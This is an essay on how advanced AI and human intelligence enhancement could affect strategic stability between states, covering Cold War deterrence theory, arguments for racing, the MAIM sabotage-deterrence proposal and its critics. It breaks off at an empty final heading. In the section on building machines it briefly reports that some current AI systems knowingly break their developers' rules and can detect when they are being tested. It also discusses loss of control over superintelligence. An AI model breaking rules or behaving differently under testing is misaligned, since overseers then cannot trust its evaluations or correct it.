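# Human intelligence enhancement, advanced AI and the strategic balance between states

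## Strategic stability and the two ways to raise intelligence

Human intelligence enhancement is any method that makes living or future people better at solving problems that require thinking. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) gives machines the same ability. Either could shift power between states, because weapons design, industry, espionage and military planning all depend on problem-solving, and a state with much more of this ability than its rivals might pull ahead of them. Rivals that expected this would have reasons to race, sabotage the leader's work or even attack. Strategists studied similar pressures during the Cold War, when the new technology was the nuclear bomb. Their central idea was strategic stability, a condition in which rival states see little to gain from striking first or building up arms against each other.

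### The Cold War idea

Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability concerns the pressure to strike first once a crisis has begun. Arms-race stability concerns the pressure to build up in peacetime for fear of falling behind.

A crisis can push two states towards war even if both want peace. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could happen to two fully rational players. Each fears an attack a little. Each also knows that the other is afraid, and that a frightened rival is more likely to attack, so each side's fear keeps increasing the other's.

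The strength of the pressure depends largely on which weapons would survive an attack. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958) argues that deterrence requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The weapons have to survive, the order to fire has to reach them, and they then have to get through the enemy's defences and destroy their targets. Many commentators of the 1950s thought that a handful of bombs would deter anyone. One of them imagined a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads and missiles facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, and judged that attacking would still be folly. Wohlstetter estimated that, even if the Americans dispersed and sheltered the ten aircraft, one of them would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

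A game-theory paper on AI races, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), reduces the point to one line of algebra. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, I the cost of mounting the strike, and V the value of success. Striking pays only if V is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and we ignore I, a first strike with a 90 per cent chance of working is tempting for any prize worth more than about 11. If the chance is 10 per cent, the prize must exceed 900, and as π falls towards zero no prize is large enough. This is why the nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and trucks, and why some analysts worry that advanced AI might one day find them.

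The same reasoning made defences look dangerous. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) described the general problem that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also take German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended. With nuclear weapons, a state that could shield its cities, or destroy the other side's missiles on the ground, would be free to attack. A missile shield therefore looked aggressive, while a submarine able to destroy cities in revenge looked defensive. Jervis saw a further advantage in submarine missiles. They are poor weapons against other missile submarines, so one side could build as many as it liked without the other needing to respond.

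The United States and the Soviet Union built some of this into their agreements. They limited anti-missile defences by treaty in 1972, and in a joint statement in June 1990 they pledged to seek agreements that would make forces more survivable and remove incentives for a nuclear first strike (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990).

James Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argues that crisis instability and arms-race instability both come from the fear of nuclear attack and differ in how soon a state expects one. A state that expects an attack within minutes may fire. With hours or days it can raise the alert level of its forces, with months it can move existing weapons closer, and with years it can build more. His best example is the Cuban missile crisis. Early in 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first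 strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. The news helped persuade him to station missiles in Cuba to make up for Soviet weakness, which led to the crisis.

Critics of the idea have a point. Governments use the term loosely. Cai, in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, describes a broader Chinese and Russian usage that covers political and economic relations as well as weapons. The founders were also inconsistent. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's thought, recalls that in July 1961 Schelling advised President Kennedy to plan for using nuclear weapons over Berlin as signals of resolve, which meant deliberately raising the danger that stability was supposed to lower. And wars mostly have political causes, as Acton accepts. He claims only that once relations have broken down for some other reason, it is much better if nobody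 feels pushed to shoot first. Similarly, the concept cannot predict a war over AI or gene editing, but it can help to identify which developments would add to the pressure for one.

### Enhancing people

Four methods come up most often.

- **Embryo selection** means choosing among embryos made by in vitro fertilisation according to traits predicted from their genes. It alters no DNA: the parents could have had any of these children anyway.
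- **Heritable genome editing** changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the change passes to later generations. In principle it could give a child gene variants that neither parent carries.
- **Brain-computer interfaces** are devices that carry signals directly between a brain and a computer. Researchers have developed them mainly to help people with paralysis communicate and control machines.
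- **Drugs**, such as the stimulants that some students and soldiers take to stay alert, act on the adult brain for a matter of hours.

How much any of these methods could raise a population's ability is disputed. The timing of the two genetic ones is much clearer, because a child from an embryo that parents choose in 2027 will not be doing research before the late 2040s.

### Building machines

Human-level AI is AI that can do almost all the mental work that skilled people do, including AI research. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

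The step from one to the other could be short. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the term now means a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving their successors. Rendall and colleagues note that in this process AI could improve chips and their mass production as well as software. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas take effect only through procurement, manufacturing and daily practice, which will not speed up at the same rate.

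As of December 2026 nobody has built a superintelligence, but the early part of the loop has begun. AI agents that write code now play a crucial role in AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably the first stage of an intelligence explosion. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have shortened quickly since then. Many people now expect human-level AI within a decade, and a few say it already exists. According to Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, many leaders of the foremost AI companies believe superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving with scale, though other researchers doubt it. Developers' control over AI has not kept pace. Some current systems knowingly break their developers' rules, and the most advanced can often detect when they are being tested.

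### How the two routes differ

| | Advanced AI | Human enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before effect | Possibly months from a breakthrough to wide use | Hours for drugs; two decades or more for embryo selection and editing |
| Visibility to rivals | Large data centres are visible; what the models inside can do is not | A single clinic is easy to miss; a national programme would run for decades and involve many families |
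| Who bears the risk of failure | Potentially everyone, including people in states that took no part | Mainly the people treated and, with heritable editing, their descendants |
| Whether a mistake can be undone | Yes, while people can still shut the system down; perhaps never after that | Drugs wear off and surgeons can remove most implants; a genetic change lasts for life and may pass on |

Delay probably matters most for stability. Jervis observed that a state with time to spare need not match every move its rivals make, because it can wait to see what they do and still recover. His example was the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought America could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters answered that if the Russians built it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Embryo selection gives rivals about twenty years to copy the programme,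 negotiate or decide that it does not work, whereas an intelligence explosion might leave them almost no time. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so two governments could honestly disagree about who is ahead.

In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a danger that everybody shares does not make states careful. Holding back in a nuclear standoff preserves the peace because the rival still fears retaliation, but holding back in the AI race does nothing to lower the chance of disaster, because the rival may go ahead and cause it anyway. The term D, which strongly discouraged a nuclear first strike, therefore drops out of the calculation. This result assumes that each state decides alone. If two governments could bind each other to wait, waiting would again reduce the risk, and much of the argument therefore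 depends on whether such an agreement is possible.

### How the question arose

Good was writing about machines, and the strategic question about states took shape in 2009 with Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions*. Several writers had called for regulation to slow AI down and allow time to make it safe. Others had replied that competition between countries would defeat any such rules, and some of them cited failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman set out how AI differed from the nuclear case. He and Stuart Armstrong then argued that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear arms, but would find it harder to agree. They based this argument partly on the danger of secret cheating. Human enhancement entered the same literature soon afterwards. In 2014 Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an analysis of embryo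 selection for intelligence, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year, treated biological enhancement and AI as alternative paths to the same end.

For some time, only a few specialists discussed this subject, but governments have since taken up the AI half of it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to open a line of communication on AI safety, and the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

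Trump and Xi remain some way apart, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. Yet according to *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the day after the two men met in Shenzhen in November. Earlier that week *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down.

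There are five competing views on what states should do. Some people want their own side to develop advanced AI first. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world, though *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) finds this claim more asserted than demonstrated. Others would deter rivals by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, a scheme that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025. Supporters of staged restrictions want states to tighten or lift limits on AI step by step until safety research catches up, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which self-interest can lead rival states to a moratorium. Advocates of human enhancement would raise people's abilities before building smarter machines, so that more capable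 people work on controlling those machines. Those who favour limited restraint and resilience expect the competition to continue regardless, and would settle for narrow agreements and better protection against accidents and attacks. Similarly, University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that Washington can cooperate on safety without trusting Beijing or slowing its own work.

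## The case for getting there first

The main argument for building advanced AI before one's rivals is that a small lead might grow. Shulman and Armstrong made this argument in 2011, and their concern was AI's effect on research. One generation of better weapons would probably not let a country disarm a nuclear rival, but if AI sped up research enough, a country could get many generations ahead before its rival caught up. They did not expect drones or other direct military uses of AI to upset the balance of power, because a country slightly behind could still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

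### How months could become years

Suppose two countries' AI programmes advance at the same pace, with one six months behind the other. The leader then builds AI that makes its research run twenty times faster. Over the next six months it makes ten years of progress, measured at the old pace, while the rival only reaches the point where the leader's research sped up, so the gap between them grows from six months to ten years.

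At that moment the gap equals the calendar lead multiplied by the speed-up, so the speed-up matters as much as the lead. If research only doubled in speed, the rival would be one year behind, which it could probably tolerate. *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*, an April 2026 Star-Telegram article about the US Treasury Secretary, mentions a lead of three to six months. With research twenty times faster, that becomes five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI progress has sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors, though the size of this effect is disputed.

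The lead stays the same in calendar time. Once the rival has fast AI, it also moves at twenty times the old pace, and it will reach the leader's present position in six months. The leader therefore has about six months to use its advantage. Shulman and Armstrong thought it might use that time to secure a monopoly on the technology and on military power, with far less spending and loss of life than the United States would have needed to preserve its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The leader could then impose safety rules on everyone and take the more dangerous later steps slowly. For people who fear AI accidents, this is probably the best reason to want a careful country to win. But Shulman and Armstrong also warned that the countries least worried about the risks would be more likely to take the lead.

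The arithmetic depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the speed-up lasts. Suppose the fast AI runs out of easy discoveries after two months. By then the leader has made three years and four months of progress, and its progress returns to the old pace. When the rival gets its own fast AI, it makes the same discoveries just as quickly, and two months later it is half a year behind again.

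The other assumption is that the rival cannot copy the leader's advances. A rival that could steal each advance within a month would never be more than twenty months of progress behind. In the nuclear record that Shulman and Armstrong cite, the first five powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so gaps of several years between rivals are realistic. But the Soviet Union came second with much help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bomb, and Britain came third after taking part in that project. An AI model is a set of files and should be easier to steal than a bomb factory.

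Supporters of racing can answer that a stolen model still needs computers to run on. Bessent said in April that the American share of the world's AI computing power had risen from between 30 and 40 per cent to between 50 and 60 per cent, and would reach 70 to 80 per cent within a few years. If he is right, a rival with the same model would run fewer copies of it and do less research with them.

### The official American case

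American officials have argued for racing since at least 2024, though they seldom rely on this arithmetic. In November of that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a Manhattan Project for AI the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined the goal as AI that matches or beats people in every kind of thinking and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It also wanted the Pentagon involved. A few months later, Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, but little interest in Congress or the new Trump administration in regulating AI companies.

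The White House published its own plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. It opens with the words "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and contains more than 90 measures to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and sell American AI abroad. According to the plan, as quoted in Asia Times, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. When the White House (2025) announced the plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" and said he wanted the world to keep running on American technology.

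This is mostly an argument about market share. It resembles the case for owning the operating system that everyone else's software needs, and it would hold even if AI never sped up research. It also implies that the contest never ends, because customers can switch suppliers. Trump's preface comes closer to Shulman and Armstrong, since he writes there that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could "reshape the global balance of power" (quoted in Carvao, 2025).

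In 2026 officials put more weight on the danger of losing. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported Bessent's view from the Beijing summit in May that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance". Bessent added that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead, which makes the lead a source of bargaining power as well as military strength. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI. Two days later Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" of the contest and China the "supervillain" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026).

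The strongest challenge to the policy came in September, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, along with Demis Hassabis of Google, said they supported a coordinated slowdown. Trump rejected the idea the next day. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) quotes him as saying that the critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins". He also wrote on his social network that China would gain most from a slowdown (*Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*, 2026).

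Bauschard asks what a country would have to lead in for "whoever wins AI wins" to be true. America could have the best model while China uses more AI in factories and vehicles, and the best model might be American in September and Chinese in October. His test is whether one side can do something that the other cannot counter, such as break into its weapons systems. The lead-growth argument is a partial answer. It holds that AI research is the ability that matters most because a country ahead in it could catch up in the others, although that country would still need time to build the factories.

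Amodei was one of the executives who asked for the slowdown, yet he accepts much of the case for racing. In the passage Bauschard quotes, he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, for two reasons. Chinese projects would run safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects escaped disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thinks the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

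Amodei believes that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but a lead of three to six months would allow half a year at most. Any further time would have to come from an agreement with China, which he proposes to seek "to the extent this is possible".

### Why not agree to stop?

People who favour racing usually answer that a rival might cheat. Shulman and Armstrong explain why cheating would matter more with AI than with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes rare materials and large, specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Other states can also punish a country that breaks a nuclear treaty, but a country that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore the punishment. On the figures above, six months of undetected cheating would be worth ten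 years of progress. There is a separate dispute about how likely inspectors would be to miss it.

The other answer, Trump's, is that restraint would hand China the lead. That objection is sound if America slows down alone. If both countries slowed down equally, America would stay ahead, and China would have more reason to complain. Each government assumed that a slowdown would favour the other. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the September proposal an American strategy of containment.

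Shulman and Armstrong thought an agreement could be very valuable if it allowed slower, safer work and shared the benefits among all the powers, so they did not conclude that states should simply race. The Trump administration has also kept talking to Beijing while competing with it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported plans for the two governments to hold their first talks by November. After the Shenzhen summit that month, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). That rule covers the use of AI in war and would not slow the development of more capable systems.

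### Enhancing people before rivals do

Davis, Dajee and Bhayana (2025) make a similar case for human enhancement in *Augmentation Nation*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center. They want the United States to treat it as a field of defence as important as cyberspace or outer space, and they warn that "delay is decline". They write mainly about soldiers, and they cover strength and endurance as well as intelligence. They expect drugs, powered exoskeletons and brain-computer interfaces to let a small force defeat a larger one, which would help to deter attacks. They fear that China might become more aggressive if it had such troops and the United States did not.

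Their comparison of the three main competitors runs roughly as follows.

| | Advantages | Handicaps | Main programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leads in basic research and biotechnology | Many agencies, no central plan; biotechnology under 4 per cent of the 2024 budget of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | Brain interfaces, safer gene editing, exoskeletons for special forces |
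| China | Quick military use of civilian discoveries; looser ethical limits | Gaps in oversight | National brain-science project, drug trials at military medical universities, public funding for genomics |
| Russia | More willing to give soldiers stimulants and pain inhibitors | Behind both rivals; short of money and under sanctions | Ratnik-3 combat suit, a reported brain-chip project |

Israel, Japan and South Korea also appear in the brief, mostly for rehabilitation technology and wearable robots.

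Davis and colleagues make eight recommendations. Five would speed up the American effort: more research by DARPA, with a board to look for ways that enemies could hack or misuse the results; more money for brain interfaces, exoskeletons and gene therapy; a White House initiative to coordinate the agencies; partnerships with private companies; and scholarships and military careers in the field. The other three would have America and its allies set limits by ruling out experiments without consent and heritable genome editing, making enhancements reversible, and pressing for global rules.

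The argument that an early lead will grow does not apply well to human enhancement. A pill that keeps a soldier alert for 48 hours does not help anyone invent a better pill, and children born from selected embryos could not improve selection methods for two decades. The case for hurrying depends instead on gaining a battlefield advantage and setting the rules.

Bill Drexel is more concerned with the rules. In *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* (The New Atlantis, autumn 2025), he argues that AI will do for genetics what calculus did for physics. He thinks the first designer babies are more likely to come from embryo selection than from gene editing. Clinics would make eggs and sperm from ordinary cells such as skin, produce embryos in very large numbers, and use AI to pick those with the best predicted traits. Researchers have already bred healthy mice from eggs and sperm made this way.

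Drexel believes China could get there first and set the norms for everyone else. China has gathered genetic data on its own citizens and, through prenatal tests, on millions of women abroad. American controls on chip exports do little to stop China, because AI for genetics needs less compute than a bid for superintelligence. He also thinks China will accept experiments that Western countries would not. In 2019 a Chinese laboratory put a human gene linked to brain development into macaques. Six of the eleven died or were aborted or euthanised, and the researchers reported better mental performance in the others. Drexel leans towards diplomacy rather than racing, and suggests an international declaration on genetic engineering like the one the State Department launched on military AI.

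### How good is the evidence about China?

The Belfer brief's evidence is weaker than its tone suggests, showing Chinese interest in biological enhancement but not a Chinese lead. Its forecast that China could lead the world in the field by 2030 closely matches the title of a 2019 US Army blog post, which the brief also cites for the Chinese army's views and research. Much of the rest of the evidence comes from two publications by the analyst Elsa Kania, dated 2019 and 2021. The brief cites a 2020 editorial in the *Taipei Times* for its claim that states such as China appear "unencumbered by ethical concerns". Its figure for China's brain-science project runs from $0.5 billion to $7 billion, which is too wide a range to support a comparison with American spending. It discusses enhanced Chinese units only as a possibility and gives no example of one.

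Drexel has better sources for some of his claims. He cites a 2021 Reuters investigation that found that BGI, China's leading genomics company, developed its prenatal test with the Chinese army and used it to improve "population quality". But that phrase could cover ordinary screening for disease, and his quotation from a BGI scientist about improving the brain in the womb dates from 2014. The case of He Jiankui, who produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, is also mixed evidence. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, at first called the experiment a "splendid triumph", but China imprisoned him after an international outcry. Drexel notes that He Jiankui is now free and plans to open a laboratory in Austin, Texas. Heliospect Genomics, the company Drexel names as offering to screen embryos for intelligence, is also American.

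## The case for deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) disputes an assumption behind the case for racing, arguing that the trailing country would not let the leader finish. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies. They named their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War.

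### How the threat works

Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence and China is not. If the American developers keep control of it, China faces a rival that could dominate it, perhaps by making its nuclear weapons useless. If they lose control, the AI itself could endanger China along with everyone else. Either outcome threatens China's survival, so China has a reason to stop the project whatever it thinks of American promises or engineering. If the American government expects China to act on that reason, it has a reason not to try to build superintelligence. The same argument applies if China is ahead.

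Under MAIM, the sabotage has to come early, while the project is still vulnerable. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, nobody can retaliate against a state that has built human-level AI and controls it, because that state already dominates its rival in every field.

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a series of escalating actions. A state would begin with espionage to find out what the rival is doing, then covertly sabotage training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Open cyberattacks would follow, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest actions gives the rival a chance to back down. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that such attacks would work because the leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data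 centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most AI laboratories have poor security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Several measures would keep this arrangement from sliding into war:

- Governments would discuss in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a war.
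- They would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.
- They would avoid fortifying them heavily. A bunker full of chips would look like preparation for a bid, much as a missile shield looked aggressive in the Cold War.
- They would leave ordinary consumer AI services alone, and over time they would agree to inspections.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterring rivals with threats of sabotage to racing them. They argue that each side in a race tries to slow the other down while speeding itself up, whereas mutual deterrence slows both.

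### When a strike would pay

Let p be the chance that the rival's project produces superintelligence if nobody interferes, L the loss that would follow, and C the expected cost of striking, including retaliation. A government that weighs only these things will strike if

p × L > C.

This example sets L at 100 and counts a nuclear war as a loss of 500. If we assume for now that every strike works, the thresholds might look like this.

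| Action | Expected cost | Pays if the rival's chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 2 | 2 per cent |
| Open cyberattack | 20 | 20 per cent |
| Missile strike on data centres | 60 | 60 per cent |

The missile strike's expected harm to the attacker is 10 from the operation and its diplomatic consequences, plus 50 from a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war. If that chance were two in ten, the total would be 110, and the strike would not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain to succeed. On these numbers, states would constantly interfere with each other's projects but rarely bomb them. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view without calculating expected harms. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over apparently harmless research, but think either might risk it if the other's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

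A government has to guess p, and it may guess too high or too low. Suppose American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips. They think it equally likely that the chips are for a national cloud-computing service, which is no threat, or for a bid for superintelligence with a 60 per cent chance of success. The overall chance that China builds superintelligence is then 30 per cent, so the expected loss from doing nothing is 30. A cyberattack that brings a loss of 20 looks worthwhile, even though there is a 50 per cent chance that it would hit the cloud service.

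Now suppose that China has discovered a much more efficient way to train AI that needs few chips. Analysts who count chips put its chance of success at 10 per cent. That makes the expected loss 10 from waiting and 20 from a cyberattack, so America waits. If the true chance is 60 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 60.

Better information would help in both cases. In the first, if inspectors could tell a cloud service from a bid for dominance, America would attack only when the project was dangerous, which is half the time, and its average loss would fall from 20 to 10.

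### Can a rival see the danger coming?

States can detect nuclear tests abroad because wind carries the debris across borders and chemists can identify it. On 3 September 1949, five days after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its air filters. President Truman announced the discovery on 23 September. A data centre releases no comparable physical evidence when an AI model gets better at research.

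Even in 1949, the filters detected the bomb only after it had been built. American intelligence had estimated that mid-1953 was the most likely date for it. Under MAIM, a warning that came after the rival had succeeded would be useless.

Jason Ross Arnold developed this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which is also the source of the cloud service example. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress may depend just as much on new algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by the R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending far less than American developers of comparable systems. Research is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it. A state that feared sabotage would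 have good reason to pretend to be behind. Arnold also describes a spiral of suspicion much like Schelling's.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute this to the race to build superintelligence and say that rivals would spy on and fear each other even without MAIM. They are right about where the fear comes from, but a government that has publicly promised to attack if it sees signs of a breakthrough is under more pressure to act on bad evidence than one that has made no such promise.

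The main remedy proposed is inspection, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand it. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see, and it needs inspections to see it. The state could threaten something else the rival values until the rival lets inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would probably resist.

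### Which project would states attack?

A missile launch is a single event that radar and satellites can detect, so the trigger for nuclear retaliation is clear. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no such trigger, because a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. He expects this stage to last for months and to be visible to rivals. Abecassis doubts both the timing and the line. He notes that others think it plausible that AI could go from automated research to superintelligence within days or weeks, in which case the line would come too late. Drawing it earlier is difficult because gains in one skill carry over to others. A model trained to write better software will also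 be better at AI research, and its developers cannot predict by how much. They may also find ways to make it more capable after training ends.

Supporters reply that most forecasts allow months or years, and that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have hinted that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid. A state can also use early, minor sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

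The power grid is a weak comparison, though, because a national blackout would be obvious, whereas two governments could easily disagree about whether AI research had become fully automatic. Amodei already credits AI with much of the recent speed-up at the leading companies, yet people still take part in the work. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor those more easily, but some of the benefits of advanced AI would arrive later.

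### What if sabotage only causes delay?

A company can restart a training run that goes wrong from an earlier saved copy, whereas a nuclear attack would destroy a city for good. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In war games he has observed, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly.

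Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, analysts at the RAND Corporation, raised a related objection in a 2025 commentary on the proposal. They argued that a state would be about as badly off giving up its AI programme as losing it to sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

The inequality was based on a strike that would reduce the rival's chance of success to zero. If a cyberattack instead reduced it from 60 per cent to 45 per cent, the attacker would avoid an expected loss of 15 but incur a loss of 20, and would do better to hold back.

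Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival carries on. The rival has to spend money on protection that it would have spent on research, and may choose less provocative methods. If it fortifies its data centres and refuses to negotiate, it also reveals its intentions. Delay is itself useful in a close race, since a country six months ahead loses its lead if sabotage sets it back six months, unless its rival is set back just as far. A commenter defending the proposal beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article counts stealing a model as sabotage too, because theft narrows the gap. Theft may be the most practical version of the idea, although it would put a dangerous technology in more hands.

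### Would limited attacks stay limited?

The victim can also threaten retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might respond to a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who took this seriously might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Missile strikes would be even more dangerous than cyberattacks, and the RAND analysts doubted that conventional missiles would be enough. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises their view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

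Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour deterrence, warn in *Against racing to AGI* that AI projects could become very resistant to milder options such as cyberattack and covert sabotage. States would then have to choose between missiles and doing nothing. MAIM therefore requires states to leave their most valuable projects open to attack, although each state would be safer if it fortified its own projects and its rivals did not. Laboratories open to Chinese or American spies might also be open to criminals and terrorists, whom Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep away from advanced AI.

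Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They expect governments to accept this as they learn what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They cite American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a modern parallel. Unlike Iran, however, China has hundreds of nuclear weapons with which it could retaliate.

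The RAND analysts' broadest objection concerned crisis stability. Each side would watch the other almost obsessively for a moment of danger that neither could identify with confidence, which might create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when stability rested on secure retaliation, because both sides prepare to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is pre-emption and say that critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. This is fair, but it means that MAIM lacks the most reassuring feature of nuclear deterrence. A state with a second-strike capability can wait to see whether an alarm is false, because it can still respond if the attack is real. A state that relies on pre-emption may lose its only chance to act if it waits.

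### Is there a stable outcome?

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, goes further, claiming that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player could do better by changing only its own behaviour. This is too strong, because every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose at random. It is harder to establish whether MAIM has an equilibrium in which both states hold back.

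The threat of sabotage can deter rival states from trying to build superintelligence if sabotage is reliable enough. Suppose a state gains 100 if its attempt succeeds and loses 20 if a rival stops it. With a one-in-six chance of success, the expected gain and loss are equal, so two rivals will both hold back if each expects the other to stop more than five attempts out of six. If each could stop only half, an attempt would be worth making.

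That assumes that states can see each other's bids. If they cannot, mutual restraint is unstable. When no state is bidding, none has a reason to carry out strikes, but once the strikes stop, a secret bid becomes attractive. The likely result is occasional secret bids and occasional attacks on harmless projects. The critics are therefore right that MAIM could be unstable, but only if sabotage is unreliable or bids are hard to see.

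### How likely is it?

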